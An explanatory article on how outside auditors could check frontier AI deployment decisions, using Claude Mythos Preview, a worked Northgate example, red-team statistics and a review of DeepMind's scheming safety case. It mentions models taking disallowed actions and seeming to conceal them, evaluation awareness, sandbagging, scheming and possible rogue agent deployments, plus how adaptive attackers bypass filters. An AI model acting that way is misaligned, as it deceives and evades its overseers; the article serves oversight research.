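# How Outsiders Could Audit the Decision to Deploy a Frontier AI Model

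## What developers know and outsiders cannot check

In an audit of an AI deployment decision, an outside party checks the evidence and reasoning behind a company's choice to put a model into use. Similar audits exist in finance and product testing, where independent auditors examine confidential records and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Proposals for AI audits of this kind mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google largely decide for themselves when to deploy these models, for whom and with which safeguards. Most of the evidence behind those decisions stays inside the company.

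### How a developer decides

A developer can deploy a model to the public, to chosen customers, or only to its own staff and systems, which is called internal deployment. As an example of limited release, OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Brundage and colleagues count internal use as deployment because a model can do harm through a company's own systems without reaching a customer.

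The details of the decision differ between companies. Anthropic describes its procedure in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model it announced on 7 April 2026. Staff begin with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They look mainly for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. They test several snapshots from the training process, including a version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it could have fulfilled it.

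They then compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. At Anthropic, whose framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on risk. The developer releases the model with a system card, which reports on its tests and safeguards. A safety case is a more demanding document that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use.

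Early signs of unusual ability in Mythos Preview led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review, the first of its kind at Anthropic, was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

### What stays inside the company

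During those six weeks, Anthropic's staff worked with a model that the public could not test. The developer's advantage continues after release, because a test score means little unless the reader knows about the elicitation behind it, which is the effort testers made to bring out the model's full ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model kept improving on simulated cyberattacks up to the largest budget tested, 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A smaller budget would have made the same model look weaker. The developer knows the budget, the tools and the number of retries behind each of its own figures, and chooses which of these details to tell readers.

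A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Anthropic looked for unspoken signs of this awareness in Mythos Preview's internal computations. That requires white-box access, which means access to a model's internal computations or weights (the numbers set during training). Customers have black-box access, so they see only inputs and outputs.

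Brundage and colleagues observe that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Anthropic did volunteer that it had found oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models can do and overestimating its ability to monitor their written reasoning. It added that it was not confident it had found every such problem, and readers cannot tell whether the list it published is complete.

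Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, since describing their weak points would help attackers. Sometimes users do not even know that a safeguard exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the model at first gave degraded help with some AI research without notifying users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai. After protests, Anthropic changed the model to either refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model, and to notify users in both cases.

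A developer is the first to see incidents that occur during internal use of its models. Anthropic reported rare cases of its models taking clearly disallowed actions and, more rarely, seeming to conceal them. Other developers may or may not publish similar reports, though the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face did become public. Outsiders see even less evidence of internal dissent. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. A system card gives the company's conclusion, but outsiders cannot tell who argued against it.

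### Measuring the gap

The best-known attempt to measure what companies disclose is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from the sources of training data to whistleblower policy. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36.

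Part of the fall may come from changes in measurement, since Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators for 2025 and added companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and then stopped. OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

The overall score is less useful for judging a deployment decision than the pattern within it. Companies tend to publish evaluation results but seldom publish enough method for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some give outside evaluators access before release. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, which can inflate test results. Many of the other indicators concern matters such as water use or the pay of data workers, so a score of 40 does not mean that 40% of the safety evidence is public.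 The models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) include Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which have all since been superseded. The index also gives companies credit for disclosing information without testing whether it is true.

### Reasons to understate and to overstate

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to understate the model's dangers. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a system is too risky to release is also competing for market position.

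Developers can also benefit from playing up danger. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a striking, much-repeated story about the model's behaviour but omitted the human prompts and interventions that had contributed to it. The article suggests that such stories are the best advertising a company could have. Fear can help with fundraising and lobbying too. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) noted that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing to raise $100 billion from investors, and that White House adviser David Sacks dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the incumbents who ask for them.

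A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive to exaggerate. One investor Olson quotes thought the Anthropic chief executive's regulatory proposals were both sincere and good for business. Outsiders need the evidence behind a warning to judge whether it is true.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, saying it was too good at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the company's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts. They also reported thousands of other serious flaws. Anthropic gave about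 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

Outsiders could inspect very little of this. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing them would have helped attackers, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some claims were "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text matches the earlier commitment. A match does not show that the flaw is serious, or which findings never got a hash. The commitment dates are also a limitation, because on the ledger that Anthropic (2026) now maintains, they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day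 a hash first appeared there.

The claim of "thousands" rested on a small sample. Human contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this rate held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticized that extrapolation. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic normally sent its contractors the most severe findings after the model had screened out minor ones, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

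The AI Security Institute, an outside body, had access to Mythos Preview and could run its own tests instead of relying on the announcement. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to finish it. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the exercise to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

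Critics focused on the information that was missing. Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had "remarkably little" with which to evaluate the decision, and in particular no rate of false alarms. A model that reports a few real flaws among thousands of imaginary ones is much less dangerous than the published examples suggest. They added that the security company Aisle had replicated many of those examples with smaller public models, though Aisle started from cases that Anthropic had already described. According to *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, the system card's cybersecurity section contained no count of previously unknown flaws. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to the headline of Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to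 promote Mythos*. OpenAI has since kept cybersecurity models from the general public too.

Later figures partly answered the complaint about false alarms. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that, as of late May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws and found 90.8% of those reviewed to be real. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, a count that includes other Claude models, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. The firms work for Anthropic and prioritize severe findings, and they had not reviewed about five-sixths of the candidates. Even so, with about 6,000 flaws confirmed, it is hard to argue that the announcement was only salesmanship.

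Outsiders have made less progress in judging whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, and it concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. Outsiders therefore had no published rule to check the decision against. To judge it fairly, they would need to know how much more an attacker would gain from Mythos Preview than from models already on sale, and how well safeguards would have prevented misuse. Anthropic was far better placed than anyone else to know either. Schneier also objected that one private company was deciding whose software got protection first, which would be a concern even if every number were correct.

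### What an audit adds to publication

Developers could close some of this gap simply by publishing more. A false-alarm rate doesn't reveal any particular flaw, and Anthropic could have released one sooner. The European Union and California have begun to require some disclosures by law. But publishing everything would be a mistake. Training methods are trade secrets, and details of unpatched flaws, biological threat models or the weak points of a safeguard would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Published material is also still the company's account of itself, and much of it needs expert reading. The Mythos Preview system card is about 245 pages long, and Anthropic concedes in it that its assessments increasingly rest on subjective judgement, such as staff reports of the model's strengths, because many of its objective tests had become too easy for the model.

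The proposed remedy is an audit, in which a qualified outsider sees the confidential material and the public gets the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues see early signs that outside scrutiny works, since government testers in the UK and the US have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that the case for audits holds whether AI proves to be an ordinary technology or an exceptionally dangerous one, because companies should not check "their own homework" in either case. He co-founded AVERI, a non-profit, to promote such audits. Audits have costs, and an auditor needs a standard to audit against. It can also be hard to trust the auditor. According to Olson, sceptics already object to METR, a leading evaluation group, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

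People often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably, but the difference matters when a company says that outsiders have "tested" its model. Evaluation means measuring something, as the UK institute did when it ran its simulated attacks. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, as an outsider would do by going through Anthropic's logs to confirm the 181 Firefox attacks. An audit uses non-public information to verify the developer's claims and to assess its systems and practices against a standard. The public learned a good deal about Mythos Preview from the UK institute's published tests, but almost nothing about how Anthropic reached its decision. Audits vary in access, depth and duration, so each conclusion needs an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it deserves.

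An auditor's reach depends on the audit surface, meaning the records, systems, models and people open to inspection. The surface is legible when an outsider can trace a decision back to its evidence. For Mythos Preview, an auditor would trace the choice of a limited release to the test results that prompted it, then to the logs of those tests, including failed runs, and would question the staff who carried out the 24-hour review. Little of this material needs to leave the company. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer's premises and systems for an extended period, can read the records there. A secure enclave, hardware that runs agreed code on data the machine's owner cannot read, can process material that neither side wants to hand over. If the auditor cannot trace the decision to its evidence, for example because nobody kept the logs, they can report an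 adverse finding, which is a conclusion that a claim is false, unsupported or in breach of the standard.

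## Turning a release decision into checkable claims

An auditor cannot check the statement "this model is safe to deploy" as it stands. It does not specify the model version, the harms, the safeguards or the level of risk that counts as safe, so hardly any observation could show it to be false. The first task in an audit is to break the statement into narrower claims that evidence could contradict.

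These claims follow the order in which a developer decides: the threshold in its safety framework, the measured capability, the performance of the safeguards, the remaining risk and the final approval. An error at any step carries through to the decision, so each step needs its own claim and records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria. Otherwise, a developer could leave out the awkward claims.

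### From threshold to decision

A vague threshold can make the rest of the chain impossible to check. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and published its clarification alongside the model. It also had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. More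 testing could not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what the tests had to show. A developer and its auditor can avoid this by agreeing on the threshold's wording, and on the test for whether a model meets it, before any results come in.

Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for makers of general-purpose AI, promise to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier above the model's current level. Precision varies even within one framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models reach the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also reach it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the change. But the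 threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, with no figure for "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Measuring the capability can be just as contentious. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a useful example for auditors because it breaks the argument into five claims and grades each separately on whether the information is clear, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees.

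The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%. Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR received only summaries of those conversations. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

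METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports of such automation. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Auditors should likewise give separate verdicts on whether a claim is true and whether the developer's evidence supports it, because a developer that reaches the right answer by a weak method may misjudge its next model.

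After measuring capability and testing its safeguards, the developer has to estimate the remaining risk. Signatories of the EU code must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and attackers who bypass the safeguards. Anthropic promises to assess the absolute risk left after safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it. It may also argue that its models add little to the risk competitors' models already pose. An auditor should treat that as a separate claim, because the total risk can be high even if one model adds little to it.

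The last claim is that the right people approved the release based on this evidence. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The EU code asks signatories to describe how they reached the decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

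### The decision record

Each step leaves records, and an auditor who arrives months later can recover only some of them.

| Step | Records to keep | What an auditor can often rebuild | What disappears unless staff log it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Dated framework, agreed reading of its terms, deciding test | The published text | How staff read an unclear term before they saw results |
| Capability | Exact model version, test protocol, tools, token budget, number of attempts, all raw outputs | New results, if the weights and test code survive | Original outputs, abandoned runs, elicitation methods that staff tried and dropped |
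| Safeguards | Versions and settings of filters and monitors, attack transcripts | Performance of a saved version against new attacks | Behaviour of a version that staff overwrote |
| Remaining risk | Estimate, assumptions, safety margin | The calculation | Estimates that staff considered and rejected |
| Decision | Names, times, papers the signatories saw, objections, deviations from policy | Signatures and some correspondence | Spoken dissent, and who knew what when they signed |

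The record needs a hash of the model's weights and a copy of its settings, because a developer can change the weights, the system prompt or a filter without changing the product name. With the hash and settings, an auditor can rerun a test. The outputs will differ, but the rerun shows whether the result is repeatable. It cannot show what information the decision-makers had.

A published figure can be impossible to interpret without the raw results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not state how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which matters more to users. An auditor could count the harmful responses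 if Anthropic kept the outputs. Kaur looked at nine such disclosures from frontier developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

Dissent is easily lost from the record because people often express it in meetings. If reviewers write down their objections before the meeting, the auditor can later compare them with the final decision. Anthropic promises to send internal feedback to the people who approve its risk reports, and then to the board and the trust. It also promises to document staff reports of possible breaches and to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. Its policy lists centralising logs of all critical AI development only as a goal. Signatories of the EU code must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This requirement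 preserves only the records that somebody made, and the auditor must still check that they are complete and genuine.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Northgate wants to sell access to a new model, Tern 2. Northgate's framework uses 40 simulated network intrusions to measure cyber capability. A model that completes at least 20 needs a filter to block attack requests, and Northgate may not release a model that completes 30 or more. Tern 2 completes 22 with its safeguards off. Northgate adds a filter and approves the release, and an auditor turns that decision into six claims.

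| Claim | Northgate's evidence | Auditor's test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get the version that Northgate tested | Hash of the weights, saved settings, change log | Recompute the hash on the machines that serve customers | A mismatch, or a change after testing |
| Tern 2 completes fewer than 30 of the 40 intrusions | Logs of every attempt, at 100 million tokens each | Repeat a random sample, then try all 40 with better tools and a larger budget | 30 or more completed |
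| The filter misses fewer than 1% of ordinary attack requests | 300 independent requests from a defined pool, with no misses | Draw 300 new requests from the same pool | 7 or more misses; between 1 and 6 leave the claim unsupported on this sample |
| A skilled team cannot find a reusable bypass in 40 hours | Transcripts of six separate attempts, all unsuccessful | Hire two new teams and let them adapt as they learn | One bypass that works repeatedly |
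| With its filter on, Tern 2 completes at most three more intrusions than the best model already on sale | Results for Tern 2 and three public models | Repeat the comparison with the newest public models | A lead of four or more |
| The release committee approved this version after seeing all the results | Signed and timed record, with objections attached | Compare the times, and interview signatories and objectors separately | A signature that predates the results, or a missing objection |

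Northgate has to set these numbers before testing. If it had chosen the limit of 30 after seeing a score of 22, the second claim would be true but useless as evidence. The comparison with public models is the weakest part of the case. An auditor can confirm a lead of three tasks, but whether that lead makes the remaining risk acceptable is a judgement, and the auditor should label it as one.

### What a clean test proves

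The claim about the filter depends on an upper bound for its failure rate. If the filter misses a fraction *p* of requests and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers use the 95% upper bound, which is the value of *p* at which a run with no misses would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

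So 300 clean trials support a claim of "below 1%" but not a much stronger one. A claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 by Kaur's exact calculation). Even that failure rate may not be reassuring for a popular product, because a filter that fails once in 10,000 attack requests would let through 1,000 of every 10 million.

Passing a small test is almost no evidence that a model is free of rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all of them about 95% of the time. A model that never failed would pass every time, so the result barely distinguishes the two. A perfect score is still good evidence against a failure rate as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time.

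A single miss in Northgate's 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, so the trials would no longer support the claim of "below 1%". The claim could still be true, since a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% will often miss one or two requests in 300. The auditor would need to see at least seven misses to be similarly confident that the rate is above 1%. With one to six misses, the auditor should run more trials or report the claim as unsupported.

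The trials also have to be independent, but test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose Northgate's 300 requests were 12 ideas, each reworded 25 times, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor would be 3.4, so the test would be equivalent to about 88 independent trials and the upper bound would rise to roughly 3.4%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly for formal reports.

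### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound applies to requests drawn from the same source as the test, but attackers choose requests that work. If a filter fails only on requests written in a particular code, even 30,000 requests in plain English would not reveal the weakness. Attackers who discovered the code would use nothing else, and the filter could fail on close to 100% of their requests. A test with no failures therefore gives no upper bound on how often a determined attacker could succeed, unless the auditor has reason to think the test resembles real attacks.

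Little data supports such an assumption. Kaur found that two popular sets of harmful prompts differed considerably from 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

The usual alternative is to hire skilled people to attack the system and change tactics as they learn. An expert who sends a hundred requests, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial, because the requests depend on each other. Northgate's six failed attacks therefore count as six trials at most. With so few trials, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%, so the result is compatible with more than a third of similar teams succeeding.

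A failed attack is better evidence of safety if the attackers are good at telling weak systems from strong ones. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that team fails, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of nine. If it would still break the unsafe system 90% of the time but the safe one 85% of the time, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate how often they would break an unsafe system, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. For a filter, the control would be a version with a known hole. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such controls but almost never report how well their testers did against them. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently from the control, which would make the result weaker evidence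 than it seems.

Test attacks before release cannot cover techniques invented afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For Tern 2, a published bypass should void the claim about the filter, even if the auditor's original work was sound.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Even if all six claims about Tern 2 hold up, someone must still argue that together they show the release is acceptably safe. A safety case makes that argument. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances.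 DeepMind used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines that argument using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering. The method divides a case into claims, the arguments that connect them and the supporting evidence. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any part of the case. A case meets the standard only if no credible doubt that could change its conclusion remains.

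Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its scope and logic, mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built three counter-cases. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

Many of the problems concerned the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The main claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while much of the text discussed only scheming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across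 Google, which has 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the "model" included its tools and memory.

They then attacked the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases ordinary controls failed without anyone having to hide anything. Knight is the weaker example because its loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, and both incidents were accidents. But they show that ordinary oversight can let a very damaging change through, whereas DeepMind had assumed it would stop all but the most skilled saboteurs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies the same gap in the scheming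 argument. The fuller RobotCorp safety case it discusses closes the gap by working through the separate routes to harm and adding controls for them.

In the first counter-case, which concerned the tests, the reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth evaluations meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Overall, the results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The reviewers added that engineers often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

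The reviewers' second counter-case was that DeepMind had barely described the human oversight it relied on. In the third, they argued that test results cannot justify a deployment without evidence about the organisation, including who can veto a release and how it controls updates, since results for one version may not hold for the next.

Some of this criticism reflects the reviewers' choice of standard. They judged the document as support for a high-stakes deployment, which may not have been its purpose. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, also helped develop Assurance 2.0. The reviewers praised DeepMind for its unusually clear argument and for publishing its evaluations. But the missing definitions would be a problem under any method, because nobody can test a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts as severe.

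Barrett and colleagues list what a developer should give its reviewers:

- **The argument:** the decision it supports, every claim and assumption, known defeaters, the weakest parts, and the evidence or changes that would overturn it.
- **The system:** the exact version, its tools and monitors, who will use it, how much autonomy it will have and who can intervene.
- **The evaluations:** the full design, prompts and tools, the reasons for each pass mark, any measures against sandbagging, and the case for thinking that the results carry over to real use.
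- **The risk analysis:** a log of hazards, numerical risk targets, possible routes to harm, and a justification for accepting whatever risk remains.

Ideally, reviewers would also run the evaluations themselves. If they cannot, Barrett and colleagues want them to see representative logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the promised controls were operating. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for frontier safety cases to draw on established practice in safety-critical industries.

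### Safety cases as advocacy

A developer that writes its own safety case has a reason to make it persuasive. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says the developer may engage in motivated reasoning towards the strongest possible argument for safety. Confirmation bias can weaken a safety case even when nobody intends to mislead. For example, staff who expect a model to be harmless may choose hacking tasks that are unlikely to reveal its dangerous abilities, then treat the low score as confirmation. A formal structure can make such an argument look more rigorous than it is.

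The standard reply is to add to the safety case a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons its argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues go further and recommend that outside reviewers try to prove that the system is not safe to deploy. They also suggest naming the company as the author of the safety case, so that employees find it easier to accept criticism.

The DeepMind review suggests that this reply is sound only if the defeaters found in the search affect whether a claim is accepted. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, but according to the reviewers it neither estimated the risks they posed nor explained why those risks were acceptable. An auditor can require an answer to each defeater before accepting the claim it would undermine. That takes time, and one round of the DeepMind review lasted three months, about twice as long as Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview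 internally before announcing it.

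## Choosing the scope and the level of assurance

Northgate's six claims all concern the release of one model to customers, as it stood on one date. An auditor could confirm all six without learning that Northgate's own engineers run Tern 2 without its filter, or that the company gave the model a web browser a week after the audit. Before testing begins, the auditor and the developer must agree on which models and departments the audit covers, over what period, and how much of what the developer says the auditor will accept without checking. These choices limit what the auditor can conclude, however good the testing is.

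### One model or the whole company

Outside assessors usually examine a single model, which is easier to define than a company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk.

An audit with too narrow a scope can miss risks in four ways. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, partner previews and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor may see only the safest one. A new tool or a looser filter can make a model riskier even if its weights stay the same. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat still causes harm once other software chains many of its actions together. And a company may protect its public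 service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured, so a thief could run the model without filters.

An audit of the whole company therefore has to cover computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware matters because computing power that nobody can account for may have been used for a model the auditor doesn't know about. Governance matters partly because an auditor can better judge how far to trust a document after learning who wrote it and under what pressure.

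METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what a wider scope can add. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make one highly resistant to the companies' security measures. An audit restricted to released products would have revealed little about this risk. The pilot was not a full audit because any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so its conclusion will not hold for long.

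### Before release, after it, or continuously

An audit before release can still change the decision, but the auditor has to meet a launch deadline and may never see the final configuration. An audit after release can draw on real use and real incidents, but by then the harm may have happened. Development and internal use also carry risks, so even an audit before release can come late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore recommends earlier testing and better forecasting of capabilities, rather than more tests just before release. An auditor who arrived when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview would have missed six weeks of internal use.

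*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists several factors that affect the timing of assessments, including the type of risk, planned increases in model size and whether the deployment is reversible. Reversibility is a good reason to vary the timing. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so some checks can follow a limited release. But it cannot recall published weights, so any audit of the decision to publish them should finish before release.

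Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor settings and model behaviour automatically and continuously. Deciding which changes should make a finding lapse is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. If every small update triggered one, no finding would last a week, but if only a new model did, a company could loosen a filter and keep its certificate.

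### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The grade describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could find with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews about one system | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells them |
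| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing and decision records; staff from several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and departures from policy in the areas they examine | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
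| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's hardware; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or a way to break well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, a small team runs its own private tests, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards and interviews key staff. The team would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. More skilled elicitation might have produced some. For Tern 2, an AAL-1 auditor could repeat the simulated intrusions but would have to trust Northgate that customers get the version it tested.

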